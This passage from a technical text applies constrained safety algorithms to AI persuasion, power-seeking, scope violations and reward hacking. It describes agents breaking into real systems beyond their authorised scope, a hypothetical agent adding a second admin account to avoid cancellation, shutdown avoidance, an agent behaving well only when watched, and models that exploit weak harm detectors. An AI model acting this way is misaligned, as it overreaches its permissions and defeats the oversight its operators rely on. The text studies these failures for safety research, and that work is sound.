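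Elite debaters, who had time to prepare and could earn cash bonuses, moved attitudes by 8.3 points relative to the control group. The AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

With random assignment, the control group shows how much people's answers would have changed on average without the persuasion. The difference between the groups is the average effect of everything the persuader said, so someone who moves 13 points after hearing good evidence counts the same as someone who moves 13 points out of guilt.

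The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it supplies. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, which is further reason to distrust self-reports.

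Akbulut and colleagues measured tactics and effects in one study of 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. On public policy, talking to the model changed more people's beliefs than reading information cards did. Telling the model to use manipulative cues made it use them more than three times as often, but did not make it detectably more effective. In finance and health, the instructions did increase some effects. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it can include the results of honest argument.

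To isolate the effect of manipulation, a trial would need a comparison assistant that argues for the same conclusion using only sound reasons. The difference between the two assistants' effects would estimate what the manipulative tactics add. Akbulut and colleagues' two versions come close to this design, but even the version without the instruction used some manipulative cues.

The timing of the measurement also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Under a 5-point limit on attitude change, the same system would fail on the first day and pass months later. The later date may be better for measuring lasting beliefs, but by then people have already given their money or cast their votes.

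### Constraining later consequences

A Seldonian method from fairness research already handles delayed effects and comparisons with an old policy. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, consider a bank that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. Its decisions affect the applicants' savings two years later. The researchers' algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), constrains this effect without a theory of how lending affects savings.

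ELF needs records from a classifier already in use, β. Each record contains an applicant's features X, whether the applicant repaid (Y), a sensitive attribute such as race, β's prediction Ŷ, and the delayed impact I, such as the savings rate two years later. The constraint function is

g(θ) = τ − E[I | θ, group],

where τ is the lowest acceptable average for a chosen group. It could be the group's average under the old classifier, so that g is above zero when the new classifier would leave the group worse off.

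The records show what happened after β's predictions, so ELF reweights them by importance sampling, as in the insulin experiment:

ĝ = τ − I·π_θ(X, Ŷ)/β(X, Ŷ).

Here β(X, Ŷ) is the probability that the old classifier makes prediction Ŷ for that applicant, and π_θ(X, Ŷ) is the probability that the new one does. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the applicant's savings are multiplied by 1.6. The rest of ELF is the standard two-stage scheme.

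The guarantee has the usual Seldonian form but requires some additional assumptions. A given prediction must have the same consequences for a given kind of person whichever classifier makes it. The new classifier may make only predictions the old one sometimes made. The world must also stay the same between data collection and use. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is strong, because data on a two-year outcome are at least two years old.

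They tested ELF on records of young people in foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether each person would have a full-time job, and the constraints required the average delayed impact to be no worse than under the old classifier, for Black and White people separately, with δ = 0.1 for each. The impact itself was artificial. The researchers computed it as

I = α·Ŷ + (1 − α)·(a random number whose distribution depends on race),

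with α = 0.9 in the main experiment. In 500 trials at each dataset size, ELF never returned a classifier that violated either constraint. With 4,096 records, it returned a classifier 91% of the time. Existing fairness methods, which constrain only the predictions, always violated at least one of the two constraints.

This is good evidence that the statistics work, but the formula makes the problem easier than a real one. The random part is the same for both classifiers on average, so each constraint only requires the new classifier to make the higher-valued prediction at least as often as the old one did. The other methods did not include this requirement. The formula also makes the assumptions about consequences true by construction, so the experiment can't show whether they hold in people's lives.

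### From loans to conversations

The delayed outcome for the streaming assistant first needs a definition. Suppose the company and a consumer body agree to count a subscriber as harmed (h = 1) if she asks to cancel, stays, and then pays for three months without watching anything. Billing and viewing records show this, so nobody has to ask her. This measure is still a proxy, because she might have stayed without being manipulated and then been too busy to watch.

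The comparison policy θ₀ could be an assistant that mentions any genuine offer once and then cancels. Comparing the candidate with an assistant that said nothing would penalise useful offers, while comparing it with a pushy one would set a lax limit. The choice shouldn't be the company's alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms' interests can conflict directly with what their users want for themselves. The constraint function could then be

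g(θ) = E[h | θ] − E[h | θ₀] − 0.01,

which allows the candidate to harm at most one more subscriber in every hundred.

Estimating g from old conversations, as ELF does, would work if the assistant chose between a few scripted moves. It fails for free text, because each conversation's weight is then the ratio of its whole-text probabilities under the new and old models. The AI replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged 294 words, or perhaps 400 tokens (the word fragments a model generates). If the new model made each token 1% more likely than the old one, one reply would have a weight of about 54, and a conversation with six such replies would have a weight of over 20 billion. A few conversations would dominate the estimate, and the test would almost always return NSF.

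The alternative is a trial of the candidate itself. If each subscriber has an equal chance of getting either assistant, an unbiased estimate is

ĝ = 2h − 0.01 for a subscriber who gets the candidate,
ĝ = −2h − 0.01 for one who gets the comparison assistant.

Suppose 3% of subscribers come to harm with either assistant and δ = 0.05. The t-test then needs about 10,000 subscribers to pass the candidate nine times out of ten. To run the same test on a vulnerable 2% of subscribers, at the same rate of harm, the company would need about 10,000 people from that group. It would have to recruit them from half a million subscribers and know in advance who belongs to the group.

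The randomisation should assign each person to one assistant for the full three months, because repeated conversations might build on one another. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. Outcomes that account records can't show, such as a changed belief, would need a follow-up survey, and people who don't reply could bias the result. In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, just over two-thirds of the participants answered the later survey.

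A trial also exposes people to an assistant before it has passed its safety test. Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities, funds and supplements because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. A company could require a candidate to meet the limit on manipulative cues before the trial, which would remove the crudest cases. Each candidate in the trial would still take three months to test. A retry after NSF would also weaken the guarantee unless the company had reserved part of δ for it.

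If a candidate passed, the guarantee would cover unused subscriptions, whatever their cause. The constraint counts harm from honest but bad advice, and it misses manipulation that fails or that does damage not found in the records. The guarantee would also apply only to the population in the trial. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

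## Power-seeking as a constraint

In a trial, researchers can follow the people an assistant has talked to and find out whether they came to harm. Power is harder to observe because it consists of what a system could do, and a system can hold power for years without using it.

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its servers and gives it the administrator password for one of them, so the agent has power over that server. The agent then installs a backup program, as instructed, and the installer also gives the agent access to every other machine on the network. The agent has gained this power as a by-product of its task. It seeks power when it later creates a second administrator account so that it can keep working if someone cancels the first.

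An agent seeks power, rather than just gaining it, when the power is part of its reason for acting. If an agent chose an installer that gave it extra access, it sought that access if it would have chosen a different installer had this one not provided it. This holds even if the agent only wanted to finish the job faster. Otherwise, the access was a by-product. Ward and colleagues define intention the same way for deception, and the test is just as hard to apply from a transcript here.

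### Average best achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function R gives every state a number and so represents a goal. The optimal value V*(s) is the most total reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s onwards, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Power is then

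POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

averaged over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From a state that leads to only one permanent outcome, such as being shut down, the agent gets that outcome's reward, so the state's POWER is 0.5. From a state that leads to a choice of three permanent outcomes, the agent can pick the best one for each goal, so the state's POWER is the expected value of the largest of three such rewards, which is 0.75.

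With n outcomes the value is n/(n + 1). That is 0.990 for a hundred outcomes and 0.999 for a thousand, so a tenfold increase in an agent's options may barely change its score under this distribution. The choice of distribution also affects which state has the most POWER. If every goal in the distribution rewards being shut down, it is the shutdown state.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition doesn't depend on the reasons for an action, so it covers both the installer and the second account.

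### What the theorems prove

An agent at a fork can go left to one permanent outcome or right to a choice of three. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four outcomes, and the best reward is on the right in 18 of them. Going right is therefore optimal in three-quarters of the cases for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

The theorems generalise this count. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right. A majority of reward functions can therefore never favour the side with fewer options. Shutdown usually has only one outcome, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when the agent could settle in several other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost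 leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open.

These results concern optimal policies in finite environments. Trained models are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but leave that to future work. They also count all rearrangements of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards on purpose. The share of reward functions for which seeking power is optimal is therefore not the probability that training produces a power-seeking model. Training on a reward also doesn't ensure that the model pursues it. The theorems are a good reason to test for power-seeking, but they don't supply a value of g for any particular model.

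A program can compute POWER exactly in a small simulated world, but nobody can list the states for the server agent or work out the best policy for each goal. A tester could put a capable system in the agent's position, give it a sample of goals and measure how well it does. This would give only a lower bound on what is achievable, while a safety test needs an upper bound. Records of the agent's ordinary work are even less useful, because they show only which of its options it took. POWER also counts legitimate acquisition, since a password gives the same access whether the company issued it or the agent stole it.

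### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use best achievable values for a different purpose, to limit the damage an agent does when its designers have given it the wrong reward. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total reward achievable on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

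R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

For instance, suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing. An action that raises the first figure to 14 and lowers the second to 8 changes them by a total of 6, which is 30% of the original total of 20. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to avoiding shutdown.

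Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version got the best outcome in all five. It reached its target without wedging a crate into a corner in one world and without bumping into a person in another. In a third, it left its off-switch alone even though this meant never reaching the target. An ordinary learning agent failed all three of these tests, and a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough in one of the worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a follow-up from 2020, found that a single random goal worked in larger simulated worlds.

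A simpler version of AUP that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though disabling it changes the agent's prospects by 250. The full version avoids this by comparing the action with doing nothing for several steps in a row.

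Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limits of AUP. Someone has to compute the best achievable values, nothing determines the right λ, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent misbehaves. Their own method replaces those values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts λ after every action:

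λ(next) = λ + η·(loss − α).

Here the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. At α = 0.05, it takes 19 clean actions to undo the extra caution that follows one violation. The long-run violation rate stays at or below α even if circumstances change, provided that the agent falls back on a safe default when its caution is high enough. Unlike a Seldonian test, this method learns from violations during deployment, so it is poorly suited to preventing a single, irreversible seizure of power. It also needs someone to notice each violation.

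A Seldonian algorithm could limit AUP's average penalty directly, but this penalty is harder to estimate than POWER. The penalty is a difference between two best achievable values, so lower bounds on both values wouldn't bound the difference in either direction. The penalty also applies to an agent that obtains access because it was told to, since that agent can then do more than one that does nothing. Comparing the agent with an authorised way of doing the task would solve this second problem, if someone could specify one for every task.

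### Annotated text games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, uses text-adventure games with labelled scenes, so it doesn't have to compute best achievable values. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses the benchmark to test a way of steering agents while they play, and describes the scoring. Every scene has a number for each of four kinds of power (watts, money, wellbeing and influence). The benchmark adds these up over a game and averages the totals over several games. Separate labels mark thirteen kinds of ethical violation.

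This is the form that ĝ requires. Each game is a record, a program can score it, and g is the average score minus a limit. The total depends on how the four units compare, since adding them treats one unit of money as equal to one unit of influence. The total also includes legitimate gains, so a character who earns a fortune can score as high as one who steals it. A user could instead count only power gained in scenes that also contain an ethical violation, which would be closer to what people object to.

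Overman and Bayati report that their method greatly reduced ethical violations on MACHIAVELLI while preserving reward, with violation rates close to the chosen targets. This is evidence that an algorithm can enforce a limit once the labels exist. People could label the games' scenes in advance because the set of scenes is fixed. The server agent's work has no fixed set of situations to label, and a model that plays a ruthless character in a story may behave differently when it has a real password.

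### Actions outside the authorised scope

For agents that do real work, testers increasingly count actions beyond what the user authorised. The user lists the systems and tools the agent may use, and

g(θ) = Pr(a run contains an out-of-scope action) − limit.

A program can often check this from logs. This is also the only one of these measures that excludes legitimate acquisition, because access the user has granted is within scope.

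The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced such counts in July 2026, when it ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models, with live internet access and some safeguards deliberately turned off. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 runs. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

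That is 8% of runs pooled across seven models, but g requires a separate rate for each model. Several of the 19 actions also came from the same run, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind. The confidence bounds in a safety test assume independent runs.

A measured violation rate can also be misleadingly low if it includes runs in which the model had no opportunity to violate the constraint. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three, or about one in 47,000, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. But the models could reach the internet only because of a misconfiguration, so most of the other runs may have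 offered no opportunity for a break-in. The rate among runs that did offer one could be far higher.

A scope count also gives little information about why an agent exceeded its scope. In Anthropic's three incidents, one model recognised that its target was real and kept going. Another reached the same conclusion but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model decided that the target was real and stopped. All three had already exceeded their scope, though only the first clearly did so knowingly. AISI said of its own incident that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". Here "by-product" means that nobody had asked for the deception. The agent still chose it as a means to its goal, and an agent that takes power for the same reason has sought that power.

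In September AISI published results from testing GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and AISI noted that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it, which is better evidence of deliberate overreach than the attack rate alone.

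OpenAI then shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The decision resembles No Solution Found (NSF) in that OpenAI withheld a model that failed a check. But these reports give no violation rate, limit or confidence level, so outsiders can't tell how strict the check was.

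The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's remark that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. Here the objective f and the constraint conflict, and a Seldonian algorithm would put the constraint first, even if the result were a less persistent agent or NSF.

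Scope is still an imperfect proxy for power-seeking. Opening an unlisted manual page breaks the rule but gives an agent no significant power, while persuading its user to widen its permissions can give it a great deal without breaking the rule. The count also depends on complete logs. AISI discovered its incident on the last of the four days of testing, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI has made since.

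### No worse than the current policy

Thomas and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm could limit scope violations relative to the current policy instead of setting an absolute limit. It could reuse the constraint function from the insulin experiment, g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ], with r′(H) = −1 for a run that contains an out-of-scope action and 0 for any other. Then g is the new policy's violation rate minus the current one's. Suppose AISI's simulated rates were the true rates. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would give g = −0.063 + 0.292 = 0.229, which violates the constraint. But if Astra were already in use, a new model that attacked in 29% of runs would have g = −0.002 and satisfy the constraint.

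The constraint requires only that the new policy be no worse than the current one. But a candidate exactly as safe as the current policy passes the test only about 5% of the time at δ = 0.05, however many runs there are, so in practice a candidate has to be measurably better. If the current policy violates its scope in 6.3% of runs and the candidate in 3%, it takes about 700 fresh runs of each for the candidate to pass a t-test nine times out of ten.

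If a company replaces its agent ten times and compares each version only with the last, the chance that at least one replacement made things worse can reach 50%. Comparing every version with a fixed limit would keep small mistakes from adding up, but each test would still use up some of the permitted probability of error.

### Actions the old policy never took

The algorithm normally estimates g without running the new policy, by using importance sampling to reweight records from the old policy, as ELF does with lending records. This works only if the old policy sometimes took each action the new policy might take, a condition known as coverage. The insulin experiment met this condition by design, because every new policy chose settings within the physician's ranges.

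Suppose the old server agent, when it lacks access to a machine, gives up 80% of the time and asks the user 20% of the time. The new agent gives up 50% of the time, asks 40% of the time, and uses a stolen password the remaining 10%. The old records contain only giving up and asking, with weights (new probability divided by old) of 0.625 and 2. Because no record contains a theft, the estimated rate of theft is zero, with no spread. A t-test would therefore pass the new agent.

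A user can still detect the problem from the weights. Their average would be 1 with full coverage, but here it is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the probability that the new agent does something the old one never did. A cautious user could count all of that probability as violations, which would give the right answer in this example but overstate the rate whenever some of the new actions were harmless.

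Language models make the gap harder to see because they give almost every possible text some probability. Suppose the old agent would steal a password once in a million runs and the new agent once in ten. Coverage technically holds, a theft has a weight of 100,000, and the estimate is correct on average. But a thousand old records would have a 99.9% chance of containing no theft, so the new agent would almost always pass the t-test. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for weights that large, but its margin would be so wide that the algorithm would always return NSF.

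Coverage is especially doubtful for power-seeking, because a more capable model can find ways to gain power that its predecessor never tried. In its July tests, AISI saw an agent target real people in a way it had not seen before. If GPT-5.5 never attacked in simulation, reweighting its records could not have predicted that Astra would attack in 29.2% of runs.

It is safer to run the new policy itself and count its violations. This doesn't require coverage, but the runs must happen where a violation can't do damage. AISI's July tests used the live internet. Its simulations were safer, but the models could notice that the environment wasn't real.

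## Why proxies fail under optimisation pressure

Running a new agent and counting its violations avoids the coverage problem, but detecting the violations still requires a proxy, such as a log, a grader, a probe or a harm score. Researchers usually measure a proxy's errors on existing models. A Seldonian algorithm searches a huge set of models for one that will pass a test on the proxy, and it can find models for which the proxy's error is unusually large. This danger grows with optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a search favours models that score well on an objective or pass a test.

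The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, any of which can defeat a constraint. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines them.

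The regressional version needs only noise. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers varies between candidate models, with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 points. A cost model misjudges each candidate's style a little, which adds an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. If both quantities follow normal distributions, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected true rate of a candidate that measures 4%:

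8 + (4 − 8)·2²/(2² + 2²) = 6%.

Half of the candidate's apparent advantage is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest version to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. A user who knew these numbers could lower the limit on the measured rate to 2%, where the expected true rate is 5%. But half of the candidates measured at exactly 2% would still have a true rate above 5%, so a guarantee would need a much larger margin.

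In the extremal version, the search leaves the range in which the proxy works. Suppose the harmful answers in a cost model's training data are usually rude, so the cost model learns to score politeness as safe. This works tolerably for ordinary answers, but a very strict limit on the average harm score can push the search towards extremely polite answers, whose politeness no longer indicates how harmful they are. *Embedded Agency* notes that this version is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

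The causal version arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Subscribers complain more often when an assistant has worn them down, so the streaming company might limit the complaint rate. But an assistant that ended every conversation with a small refund would attract fewer complaints while wearing down just as many people.

In the adversarial version, an agent with goals of its own games the proxy. The robot gardener Beta planted native flowers only when its owner visited, so it would satisfy any limit on the share of visits in which the owner finds the wrong plants. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this version, because their models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and they warned that their results might not extend to models that were.

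### What held-out data can fix

Gao and colleagues also describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is then a model's score on a finite sample, and the goal is its score on everything the sample represents. A Seldonian algorithm handles this case well. Write ĝ_c(θ) for the average of the sample estimates on the candidate data. The amount by which a model is worse than it looked during the search is

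g*(θ) − ĝ_c(θ) = [g(θ) − ĝ_c(θ)] + [g*(θ) − g(θ)].

The first bracket is the part due to chance, which the safety test exposes because it uses fresh data.

The second bracket is the proxy error. A cost model that gives polite insults a low harm score does so in both parts of the data, so the safety test can't reveal the mistake.

### Three models and one detector

Suppose a user wants at most 5% of a model's outputs to be bad. A detector flags outputs it classifies as bad, and the user limits the flagged rate to 5%. The detector never flags a good output, but it misses some bad ones. The search has three candidates:

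| Model | Usefulness | Flagged outputs | Truly bad outputs | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| B | 0.70 | 4% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| C | 0.80 | 1% | 20% | 19 points |

The user would want B, the most useful model whose true rate is within the limit. The algorithm returns C, because C is the most useful model overall and its flagged rate is far below 5%.

More data makes this outcome more likely. With 1,000 held-out outputs, C passes the Hoeffding test about 70% of the time, since an unlucky sample can contain more than the 11 flagged outputs the test allows. With 2,000 outputs, C passes almost every time. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, because C's true flagged rate is below 5%.

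A stricter limit makes things worse. At 2%, the algorithm rejects B and still returns C.

Correcting for the detector's misses doesn't help either if the user measured them on other models. The detector catches 67% of A's bad outputs and 89% of B's, but only 5% of C's. A user who had tested it on A would multiply every flagged rate by 1.5 (1/0.67) and conclude that 1.5% of C's outputs were bad. The correction fails because the detector's sensitivity depends on which model the algorithm chooses.

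The more candidates the search examines, the more likely it is to find a model like C. If one candidate in 1,000 is like C, a search that examines 10 candidates has a 1% chance of finding one, while a search that examines 5,000 has a 99% chance. Training that adjusts the weights in small steps can find one faster, because each step moves towards models that are more useful without being flagged more often.

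### When no search can exploit a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy is safe however hard anyone optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. B and C are such a pair if a lower flagged rate counts as better.

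Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while leaving fewer rooms clean. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

Such safe simplifications disappear once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. For example, suppose the best policy scores 1 on both measures, the worst scores 0 on both, and a third scores 0.8 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A policy that chooses at random at the start, following the best policy with probability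 0.6 and the worst otherwise, scores 0.6 on both measures. It therefore ranks below the third policy on the proxy but above it on the true reward. Any disagreement between the two measures allows a mixture like this.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy. With a finite set of policies, such as the 28 options in the insulin experiment, there is always an unhackable proxy other than the true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the user's proxy is unhackable.

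The impossibility result does not carry over to constraints. An objective has to rank models correctly, whereas a constraint only has to keep out the bad ones:

if g(θ) ≤ 0, then g*(θ) ≤ 0.

A proxy can meet this condition and still rank models badly. Suppose the owner requires at least one clean room. "Clean the attic" is hackable as a reward, but as a constraint it guarantees that the requirement is met. It would not do so if the owner required two clean rooms. Similarly, a detector that flagged every bad output and many good ones would be a safe constraint despite being a poor objective, though it might often lead to No Solution Found. The detector in the three-model example errs only in the opposite direction, making models look better than they are.

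Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to maximising a reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Constraints are still worthwhile for blood sugar, because a doctor can state a limit more easily than a trade-off. The objection is stronger for deception, which is hard to define in a reward and equally hard to define in g.

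Skalse and colleagues add that their definition is strict, since it counts any damaging pair of policies, including one that a particular search may never find.

### Scores that improve while quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured how soon a search finds the faults in a learned score. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

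They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d),
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so someone who saw only the proxy would not know when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

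With larger proxy models and more training data, gold scores were higher and declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers attribute the shortfall in the initial gain mostly to the regressional version of Goodhart's law and the later decline mostly to the extremal version.

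These experiments used the language models of 2022, but the pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to work out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model satisfies

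gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Square-root growth in log M also fitted their experiments closely.

The bound applies equally to a harm score learned from comparisons, because a fall in harm is a gain in the negative of harm. Even if all 300,000 comparisons were relevant to every prompt, true harm could fall by at most about 5.2 standard deviations. A user can set the limit on the harm score as low as they like, but if a candidate's score then fell by 8 standard deviations of true harm, at least part of the fall would be error, assuming the model holds and the score is on the right scale. Collecting more comparisons would increase the achievable reduction only slowly, since doubling it means raising M, the number of comparisons, to roughly its fourth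 power.

A constraint puts less pressure on the proxy than an objective. An algorithm that maximises a score can always do better by raising it further, whereas a Lagrange multiplier falls once the average harm score is under the limit. A moderate limit may therefore end the pressure on the proxy before the proxy fails. But the search still maximises f, and if bad answers are often more useful, this tends to select the bad answers that the proxy misses. The algorithm arrived at C in this way, and C's flagged rate is no lower than A's.

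Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to address this problem in language models trained on several reward models at once, each for a different aspect of quality. Each reward model has a point beyond which a higher score stops meaning better answers, and they found that correlations between the reward models affect where those points lie. Their method constrains training so that no score passes its point, and uses Lagrange multipliers to set the weight of each reward model. This improved performance in their evaluation.

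For a harm score, the equivalent would be a floor as well as a ceiling, such as an average score between −9 and −4. A Seldonian algorithm could enforce both limits, but finding the floor requires an independent measure of harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method for comparison, finds the point by training without a KL penalty and plotting the results against a gold model. A floor also catches only suspiciously good scores, so it would have to exclude A to exclude C.

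### Rare and extreme errors

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, and the hope is that the proxy stays reliable there. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this hope can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If X has a heavy tail and V does not, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and a true value no higher than the starting model's.

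Suppose a cost model that scores answers for harm mistakenly gives −10,000 to one answer in a million. A language model that learned to produce such answers once in a thousand times would lower its average harm score by about 10. The other 99.9% of its answers could be as harmful as before, and its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.006. The larger spread of scores would widen the margin in a t-test, but the margin shrinks again with enough data.

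Penalties are not the only case. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among the options whose proxy reward is at least t, which is closer to how a constraint works. As t rises, the expected true value of the chosen option is

E[V | V + X ≥ t].

If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, this expectation tends to the plain average of V, so an extremely strict limit selects options that are, on average, no better than untested ones. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expectation instead grows without bound, provided V has no upper bound, so stricter selection keeps improving the average result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, finding that the proxy and the goal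 are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring thousands of random and machine-written texts and searching for texts with extreme scores. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails, although the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

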